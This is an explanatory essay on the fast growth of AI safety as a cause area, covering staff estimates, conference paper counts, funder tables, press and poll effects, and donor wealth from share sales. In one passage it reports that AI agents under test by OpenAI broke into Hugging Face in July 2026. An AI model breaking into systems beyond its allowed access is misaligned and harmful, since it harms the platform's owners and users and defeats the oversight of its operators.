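# How fast-growing cause areas attract money and people, and the risks of growing too quickly

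## What is a cause area, and how fast has AI safety grown?

A cause area is a problem that people treat as a unit when they choose where to donate or what work to do. Global health, animal welfare and AI safety are examples. The term is used mostly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and act on them. Effective altruists tend to compare problems before charities. They ask how large each problem is, how much extra effort could achieve, and how few people already work on it. Once enough of them choose the same problem, a field forms around it, with its own charities, research groups, training courses and job boards.

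AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. In 2010 a few small institutes did nearly all of it. By 2025 the field had roughly 1,100 full-time staff, and in 2026 its funders expected to give well over a billion dollars. One worry about growth like this is dilution, a fall in a field's average skill, shared understanding or focus as it takes in newcomers. Another concerns absorption, a field's ability to spend more money without each dollar achieving much less. A third is funding concentration, a field's dependence on few grantmakers or few underlying sources of wealth. These worries are best documented in effective altruism, because its members argued publicly about their movement's growth for years.

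Direct work is work on the problem itself. In AI safety, examples include testing whether a model deceives its users and drafting rules on how companies must test their systems. Field-building adds people, organisations or infrastructure to the field, for example through courses and fellowships. The two overlap, since a fellow who runs experiments under a mentor is both learning and doing direct work.

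A donor owns the money, while a grantmaker decides or advises where it goes. One person or organization can be both. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that staff at the largest grantmaker in AI safety assess proposals, renew and enlarge grants to groups that have done well, and look for gaps, then recruit founders to fill them. A new hire there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Some donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets them take a tax deduction immediately and choose grants later. The payout rate is the share of its assets that such a fund or a foundation gives away in a year.

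### The main organisations

GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, searches for charities that do the most good per dollar, mainly in global health. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. A partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures grew into Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money, so Good Ventures is mainly the donor and Coefficient Giving the grantmaker, though Coefficient Giving now also advises dozens of other donors. It makes grants in about a dozen cause areas, including AI safety. Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to research global public health and was at first a little sceptical of the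 interest in AI. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, 43 of the 119 Coefficient Giving staff who work on grants are now on AI-focused teams.

Several smaller funders come up repeatedly. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on the advice of part-time recommenders. Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many to individuals, from 2017 until August 2026, when the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. Manifund runs a platform where donors publicly fund projects.

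Among field-builders, the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the wider movement and its events, 80,000 Hours gives career advice, and MATS places new researchers with experienced mentors. BlueDot Impact teaches courses and since 2026 has also made grants on a large scale. Direct work happens at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, at university groups, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and in safety teams inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

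### Grievance and resources

Sociologists once explained the rise of a movement mainly by the discontent behind it. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, proposed treating discontent as one factor, sometimes a secondary one. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement. In their view, the difference lies in how much money, time and organisation somebody manages to gather. One of their examples was Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Older people no doubt needed help with medical bills, but they did not form groups over it by themselves. They were organised by a lobbying group that the union federation AFL-CIO had created, and only after a bill was before Congress.

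McCarthy and Zald's vocabulary for social movements carries over to cause areas fairly well. They define a social movement as a set of preferences for change within a population. The organisations that pursue those preferences form a "social movement industry", which is close to what people now mean by the field around a cause area. Adherents agree with the goals and constituents give money or labour, so much of the practical task is turning adherents into constituents. They also borrowed the term "conscience constituents" for supporters who do not stand to gain directly if the movement succeeds. The term fits donors to malaria charities or farm animal welfare well, but it fits donors to AI safety less well because anyone who fears a global catastrophe expects to be among its victims.

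McCarthy and Zald used this to derive several hypotheses about wealth. As people and institutions gain discretionary resources, meaning time and money they can easily move elsewhere, movements receive more in total and a larger share of those resources. When more money is available to movements, new organisations are more likely to form to compete for it. The wealth of conscience supporters matters regardless of how wealthy the beneficiaries are, because having many rich sympathisers gives entrepreneurs a reason to build organisations for them to fund. This would explain how animals can have well-funded advocates without being able to pay for them.

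The theory's inventors called it partial, drew mostly on American left-wing organisations, and regarded the hypothesis about total wealth more as an orienting idea than a testable claim. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course reading list, calls some of the hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. For AI safety, the useful part is the warning that a headcount cannot show whether a field grew because more people came to see a danger or because someone with money decided to pay for work on it.

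### People

Effective altruists count the people working in a field partly because they think an extra person achieves more in a neglected field than in a crowded one. The most complete counts of AI safety staff come from Stephen McAleese, who measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one FTE.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defined AI safety narrowly, as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes topics such as bias or the safety of self-driving cars. McAleese listed 21 technical and 12 non-technical organisations and added a category for everyone else, such as independent researchers. He estimated the number of people in each from team pages, conversations with employees, author names on publications and LinkedIn. The estimates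 totalled 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, with a combined range of 140 to 761. He rounded these totals up to 300 and 100, which gave the widely used figure of 400.

Three years later, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones with about 500. McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. The growth curves he fitted to the data for 2010 to 2025 rise more slowly than a comparison of his two totals would suggest.

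| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth implied by the two totals | Yearly growth fitted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| All FTEs | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | – |

Part of the gap is a matter of dates, because the fitted curves include the slow decade before 2020. The method of fitting widens it. McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety staff already appear in 2010. That inflates the early years and flattens the curve. (He also fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, and a straight line has no constant percentage rate, so the 30% is only a rough average.)

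The non-technical row has a more serious problem because the two lists don't cover the same organisations. The 2025 list includes twelve non-technical organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and The Future Society, that existed in 2022 but are missing from the earlier list. They account for 123 of the 500 FTEs. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge rose from 4 to 25 FTEs. In 2022 McAleese lowered his figure for the centre after a reader objected that few of its staff worked on safety. In 2025 a researcher at the centre made a similar objection and suggested that perhaps a quarter of the 25 belonged in the count.

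The true growth rate is roughly between 17% and 40% a year. The organisations on the 2025 lists that date from 2022 or earlier had about 680 FTEs in 2025. If they had been that large in 2022, the field would have grown by 17% a year. That rate is too low because some of them have grown since then. McAleese's estimate of Anthropic's technical safety staff, for example, rose from 15 to 40. The 40% rate is too high because the first list left out many people. A field doubles in a little over four years at 17% and in about two at 40%, so the uncertainty matters for planning.

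Some of the growth owes little to effective altruism or philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation did not exist in 2022. By McAleese's estimates, they had 135 full-time-equivalent staff between them in 2025, about a fifth of the apparent increase of 700. McCarthy and Zald had noted that authorities may become supporters of a movement and supply it with resources.

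A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, pointed out that the technical list omits many Chinese groups and many academics who do safety research without using the label or joining a safety organisation. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while the list has 10. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. The lists also include some people who shouldn't be counted, since not everyone at a listed organisation works on safety. They also mix direct work with field-building. For example, MATS and the London Initiative for AI Safety both appear on the technical list.

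Other estimates show how uncertain all these numbers are. The 2023 post *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* combined three methods, one of which gave a mean of 580 technical FTEs with a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848, wide enough to include both of McAleese's technical totals. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, a comparison based on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies. Nobody appears to have repeated the full count for 2026, and the 1,100 is surely out of date. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people within six months of 2026, and the research group Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

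### Papers

Research output, a second measure, has grown much faster. A team with a small grant from BlueDot Impact looked at every paper accepted from 2019 onwards by the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety in the sense of frontier risks and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 were classed as AI safety. The figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

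| Conference year | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical headcount doubled. Existing staff cannot have become eight times as productive, so most of the difference seems to come from researchers the headcount never included. The classification team searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and for 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. They estimate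 that the search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would not change the results much. The organised field publishes more every year, but its share of the papers classified as safety is shrinking.

Relabelling may explain some of the rise. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so the results depended on how researchers described their work. Someone who studies adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model fail, could have called this robustness research in 2019 and safety research in 2025 while running much the same experiments. Such relabelling is possible in the largest topics in the safety class. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network (657 papers), and adversarial robustness (298) both interested machine-learning researchers before AI safety was a common label. The share rose most steeply in 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%,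 once chatbots had become a main object of research and it was normal to study how to train them to behave or trick them into misbehaving. The team admits that the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes is fuzzy. The paper counts also don't measure how much of this work bears on severe risks.

AI-assisted writing makes every kind of paper easier to produce, and the three conferences together accepted about two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. This inflates the number of safety papers but should not change their share of the total, unless AI helps more with safety papers than with others. It may, since many safety papers consist of tests on existing models, but nobody has shown this. The share is therefore the better measure of the field's growth, and it rose about sixfold over those three years.

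The conferences also miss much safety research, because researchers often publish in workshops, as preprints or reports, or on blogs. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, has only 9 papers in the set, although Redwood Research has built much of its programme on it.

### Money

The most recent overview of AI safety funding is Manifund's table of the field's main funders, last updated on 1 November 2026. The 2025 column mostly records grants already made, and the 2026 column is a forecast.

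| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
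| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The sums suggest that giving more than tripled within a year, with over half of it from Coefficient Giving in both years. The like-for-like increase is somewhat smaller. Giving by the eight funders with an amount above zero for 2025 rose from $566 million to about $1,436 million, a factor of two and a half. This fits with the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which said in the version first posted on the forum LessWrong that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new converts.

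Each column has its own faults. Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 comes from two incomplete public lists of grants, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, in July 2026, but neither list includes it. The Astralis Foundation's entry is blank, although the foundation had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some money may also be counted twice. For instance, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new system for several donors to choose grants together. Manifund thinks that this double counting does not change the overall picture.

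The forecasts are less reliable than the record of past grants. The LessWrong edition of the bulletin forecasts about $350 million for Longview Philanthropy in 2026, which it calculates by doubling the rise in a running total over the first half of the year. The November edition gives $200 million, based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed. Manifund estimated full-year totals for BlueDot Impact and for its own platform by extrapolating from ten months of grants. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of it would count as AI safety under a strict definition.

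Sources differ on what the largest number in the table covers. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, while a Coefficient Giving job advertisement gave about the same amount for AI and biosecurity combined. By September, Muehlhauser's description looked closer to the truth, since Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building, plus more than $150 million to biosecurity. Its commitments to the same AI work were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. These figures are the best evidence of a trend in funding because they come from one organisation and use one definition. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

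These are commitments, however, and a grantee may spend them over several years. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million covers three. In a year with large multi-year grants, the total committed will therefore be larger than the amount those grants add to the recipients' budgets that year.

Older estimates of AI safety funding used other definitions, so using them to extend the series backwards could be misleading. Manifund's own grants database is an example. *Announcing Trace* put the database's total at $2.8 billion in August 2026, and by November it was $3.5 billion. The database includes rough estimates and some grants for animal welfare. It also goes back more than a decade, so its total rises whenever someone enters an old grant, even if nobody has given more.

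Even allowing for all of this, money has grown faster than staff. If headcount rose by 40% in 2026, the top of the plausible range for earlier years, and the like-for-like estimate of funding growth is about right, the field would have nearly twice as much philanthropic money per person as in 2025. For comparison, Epoch AI's new grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four years.

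## Does press coverage bring in money and recruits?

AI safety gained most of its staff and money during years when AI was constantly in the news, but the timing alone doesn't show that the news caused the growth. Coverage brings in recruits and donations only if people complete several steps. They have to hear of the problem and find it respectable, meaning that serious people work on it and joining them would not look foolish. Then they need a way in, such as a course, a vacancy or a fund that accepts donations, and they have to apply or give. People drop out at every step, and the number of places also limits growth. If a burst of coverage reached a million people and one in a thousand applied for a course with fifty places, the course would still train only fifty.

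Pollsters measure the first step fairly well, and surveys of people already in a movement provide some evidence of how they joined. The best causal evidence on the last step comes from disaster relief, where economists have compared aid and donations with evening news coverage. Respectability is the hardest to measure, although much of the campaigning described below sought it.

### How people say they arrived

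In *EA Survey 2022*, part of a recurring voluntary survey of effective altruists, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 13.5% from 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. The same three sources were the most common in 2024, at 17.9%, 15.8% and 12.7%, while about 8% named a local or university group.

Journalism makes up a small part of the third category. In 2024, 111 people named a book, 65 an article and 24 a blog. Another 136 said they heard of effective altruism on a podcast, half of them on Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. Few named a video (2% of men and 0.4% of women, leaving out TED talks). The most frequently named article, with six mentions, was Peter Singer's philosophy essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Three people named a New Yorker profile, and three had learned of effective altruism from articles about the failed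 crypto exchange FTX and its founder, who had been one of the movement's main donors.

Friends seem to matter even more after the first contact. Among highly engaged respondents in 2024, 61% said that personal contact with effective altruists had been important for getting involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. Some of this gap must exist because becoming more involved also leads people to meet more effective altruists.

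These surveys probably understate the role of the press. Someone who heard of the movement from a friend will name the friend, even if the friend had read about it in a newspaper. The samples also over-represent people who follow the movement's own channels. Almost a fifth of the 2024 respondents reached the questionnaire through 80,000 Hours, and excluding them lowers the share who first heard of the movement there from 15.8% to 11.5%. More importantly, the respondents are effective altruists, while most people who have recently written AI safety papers have no visible link to the organised field. A machine-learning student who took up the subject after reading about it in the news would not appear in the data.

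Donors are harder to survey, but one interviewee in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer*, a 2020 collection of unattributed interviews, said that almost none of the philanthropists they met outside the movement knew what effective altruism was.

### Four bursts of attention

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained little about what to do, but after its publication people could no longer easily claim that only cranks worried about extinction.

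American opinion on AI changed sharply around this time. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked adults since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Survey year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
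| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is the clearest measured change that accompanied any of these events. But ChatGPT, the letter and the statement came within six months of one another, so yearly polls cannot separate their effects. They also cannot separate the effect of news about AI from that of people's own experience with a chatbot.

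Governments also reacted in 2023. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November and founded what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute and its European and American counterparts hired staff, so some of the attention of 2023 probably led to jobs through government action.

The evidence that press coverage drew in researchers is mostly timing. Safety's share of conference papers rose steeply in 2024, about when one would expect if the events of 2023 had drawn people in, but many researchers would have started testing chatbots without any press campaign. McAleese's growth curves cannot settle the question because he used 2025 headcounts for earlier years, which hides any surge in hiring at organisations that already existed.

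In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. It made the New York Times bestseller list. Pew's measure rose from 50% to 52% between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, which could be sampling error. A book like this might still matter a great deal if it persuaded a few hundred engineers or one billionaire, a change too small to show up in a national poll.

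In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving made its unusually large commitments the next month, but much of the work on them probably came before the break-in, because grants of tens of millions of dollars usually take months to prepare. Manifund also remarked that new converts had not yet brought in much money, which is another reason to doubt that the break-in led to the commitments.

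Two polls from September 2026 followed the break-in. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A single poll taken after an event cannot show what the event changed. There seem to be no published before-and-after figures for course applications, site visits or small donations following the book and the break-in, so only the timing is known.

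### What disaster relief shows

Serious events attract both journalists and help, so it is hard to tell whether the journalists brought the help. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. American network news covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19%. To isolate the effect of coverage, the researchers used competing news, which changed a disaster's chance of being on television without changing how much its victims needed help. Evening bulletins have a fixed length, so the Olympic Games or a celebrity murder trial can keep a flood in Asia off the air.

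"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" measured how busy the news was by the minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories. When those stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief fell by 3. If busy news affects relief only by crowding out coverage, the drop in coverage must have caused the drop in relief. Dividing 3 by 4 suggests that coverage raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points for disasters whose coverage depends on how busy the news is. A fuller estimate, which also uses the Olympics and adjusts for the numbers of people killed and affected, is 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

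That large number applies to marginal disasters, those that make the news only on a quiet day. Coverage matters less for a catastrophic earthquake, which will get relief anyway, or a minor landslide, which is unlikely to get any. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg thought the average effect was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

A scandal at home might distract officials as well as broadcasters, so Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of each year with the busiest news and compared only medium and quiet periods. They reasoned that a quiet news period would not itself lead officials to declare more disasters. The effects were as large or larger. The results also changed little when they dropped the most politically charged Olympics. They could not tell whether coverage worked because viewers lobbied politicians, because officials wanted good publicity, or because officials learned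 from it what the public cared about.

*Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* (Brown and Minty, 2006) examines daily online donations to eight American relief agencies in the 100 days after the Indian Ocean tsunami. An extra minute of network news coverage of the tsunami was associated with a rise in that day's donations of about 13% of the daily average. To check that coverage was the cause, Brown and Minty used American military casualties in Iraq, which took up airtime but gave nobody a reason to donate to tsunami victims, and the estimate hardly changed.

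The estimate changed a great deal before publication. In Brown and Minty's published version (2008), which covers seven agencies, an extra minute of television or an extra newspaper story was associated with a 16.5% to 20.8% rise in donations, but the estimate based on Iraq casualties was about 2.5% per minute. The published figure deserves more weight, but such a large change between two versions of one study is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Both versions found that coverage raised giving, though the later one suggests that a simple comparison of news and donations exaggerates the effect about sevenfold.

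Donations after the tsunami also depended on things other than coverage. They jumped on 31 January 2005, the last day on which Americans could deduct tsunami gifts from their 2004 taxes. By the working paper's estimates, the deadline raised donations about as much as 17 extra minutes of network news. Giving fell as the weeks passed, even after allowing for the decline in coverage. Coverage had no detectable effect on donations to two of the eight agencies, and another agency may have received slightly less when television coverage increased, perhaps because its regular donors gave elsewhere.

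The kind of story seems to matter too. In *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?*, Brown and Wong studied donations after the cyclone that hit Myanmar in 2008. Reports of events were associated with higher giving on the same day, while human-interest stories and stories about institutions had no discernible effect. Donations for the earthquake in China that same month appeared to compete with those for Myanmar. If the same holds for AI, news of a break-in by rogue agents should raise donations more than a sympathetic profile of a safety researcher, and some of that money would otherwise have gone to other causes.

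### From relief to careers and large gifts

I expect press coverage to have a smaller and slower effect on AI safety careers than on tsunami donations, and one that is much harder to detect. A tsunami donor saw the damage on television, already considered relief agencies respectable, and could give within minutes. Amazon put a donation link on its site and raised $2.5 million for the Red Cross in a day. Someone who wants to work on AI safety may need months of study and several applications before anybody pays them. Coverage that fades in a week can prompt them to start, but it can't keep them motivated through that whole process.

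It is less clear whether press coverage affects large gifts. Professional grantmakers have written criteria and time to investigate. The officials in Eisensee and Strömberg's study were also professionals with written criteria, and the news still swayed them, but they often had to decide quickly, and for most of the period an ambassador's declaration released at most $25,000 at first. A $70 million grant gets more scrutiny than that. In a small survey that Brown and Minty cite, 11 of 15 British philanthropists said that the media had inspired them to give, but this does not show how much they gave or whether they would otherwise have given to something else.

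Press coverage may matter most for people who are still undecided. Coefficient Giving had funded AI safety for years before ChatGPT, so more coverage was unlikely to change its view of the problem. Coverage is more likely to influence a wealthy person who has heard of AI risk and half believes in it, or a minister deciding whether to found an institute. Because there are few such people and their decisions are large, the effect would appear as occasional big jumps in funding rather than a steady flow that follows the headlines.

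### Does the attention last?

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to a domestic problem for long. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public is not.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also becomes confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from many of them.
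4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another problem takes the stage.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals, but the organisations founded during the boom usually survive.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that they tend to hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and lack lasting excitement. AI fits the second condition well, since millions of people use it and rich companies sell it. It fits the other two badly. Extinction would affect everyone, and in a poll reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. AI has also stayed interesting, because new models and accidents keep arriving.

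The polls show no decline like that of the fourth stage. Concern in the Pew series has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. Gallup (2026) describes two years of improving attitudes, but these reversed in 2026. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults in the Gallup survey now think that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among those aged 18 to 29, the group that courses and fellowships mostly recruit, it is nearly half. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five surveys with different questions and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them, so the results do not depend on one pollster's wording.

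But Downs wrote about attention, and these polls measure concern. People can tell a pollster they are worried about human survival and then not think about it for a month. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's AI surveys, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not front of mind for the general public, and that about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some questions. A better test of attention would track how many people name AI, unprompted, as the country's most important problem. People's concern about AI also extends beyond the field's own subject. In its commentary on its September poll, Quinnipiac noted that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

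Downs's claim about the fifth stage has more direct support. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the American federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the height of public concern. In areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after it than before. Some of this increase may only reflect the growth of government, which left more offices to reorganise, but the government also tended to found new bodies more often after the peak.

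The AI institutes founded after 2023 fit this pattern and have survived so far, though they may not last. Downs's own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, outlived the public's interest in the War on Poverty, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Because organisations can outlast public interest, a field has a reason to turn a burst of attention into organisations and budgets quickly, which is also how fields end up growing faster than they can manage.

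### Hostile coverage

Some of the attention came from reporters who saw the field itself as the problem. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the article feared that this network would draw Congress away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes, and would promote licensing rules that suited established AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

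Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon ran its fellowship independently and did not use it to push a policy agenda. This answers the charge that a billionaire was giving orders, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that a funder can influence policy just by choosing which experts to pay for. The argument that licensing would benefit the leading AI companies looks weaker in hindsight, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded.

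Effective altruists who model their movement's growth distinguish awareness of an idea from inclination to like it. Hostile coverage can raise awareness while making people less inclined to like the idea. Three survey respondents discovered effective altruism through articles about FTX, so even terrible publicity brings in some people, but it may put off many more who never fill in the survey. In *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, Dina (2026) described the movement as still recovering from FTX nearly four years after the collapse.

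The stories about policy networks do not seem to have turned Americans against regulating AI. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But most Americans have probably never heard of Horizon. Any damage from the reporting would be among congressional staff who became warier of taking a fellow or a briefing from a group with the same funder, and a national poll would not detect that.

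## Why does donor money arrive in surges?

The people who fund young causes often come into their money all at once. A large, old charity can rely on many small donors with steady incomes, but a young cause has few supporters, so its budget depends on whether one or two of them are very rich. Those rich supporters usually made their money by founding a company or joining one early, and they hold most of it as shares.

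### From shares to causes

A founder can be worth billions on paper and still have little cash, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. That changes when the company lists on a stock exchange, is bought, or arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Anthropic opened a tender offer for up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* After an event like this, hundreds of people may be able to afford large gifts in the same month.

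AI safety has been through this before on a smaller scale, with money that Moskovitz made from Facebook and Tallinn made from Skype. Moskovitz and Tuna started Good Ventures a year before Facebook listed, whereas earlier technology founders had mostly waited to start giving until long after a listing, often until they retired. Even so, their giving took more than a decade to reach its present size. The Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total since 2014 at more than $8 billion. Smith reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 alone.

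Where donors give depends a lot on whom they know. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give little at first because they are busy and need time to decide what to do. A cause that their colleagues already discuss has an advantage. At Anthropic, such causes include AI safety and global health. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, were still doctoral students when they discussed how to find the most effective charities. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

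Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They were a tiny fraction of the company, which had 5,300 employees by November, and the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. But ties to the movement seem strongest among the founders and early staff, who probably also own the most shares.

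### What turns interest into gifts

Anthropic gave its early employees an unusually strong reason to donate. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company matched their donations three to one, so an employee who gave $1 million of shares directed $4 million to charity. About half of all employees take part in matching. The company pays its match in Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, these shares have the same rights to profits as ordinary shares but no vote, and generally become ordinary shares when sold to an outsider. The match therefore costs the company no cash, but slightly reduces every other shareholder's percentage stake. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes the cost as a non-cash expense in the figures that Anthropic gave prospective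 investors.

American tax law also rewards people for giving shares instead of cash. Suppose a founder paid almost nothing for shares now worth $100 and would owe $30 in tax if they sold them. The founder could sell the shares and donate the remaining $70, or donate the shares directly and give the full $100, because no tax is due on the gain. A founder who donates the shares can usually also deduct the gift from taxable income. The deduction is worth most in a year of unusually high income, which for many employees will be the year they can first sell.

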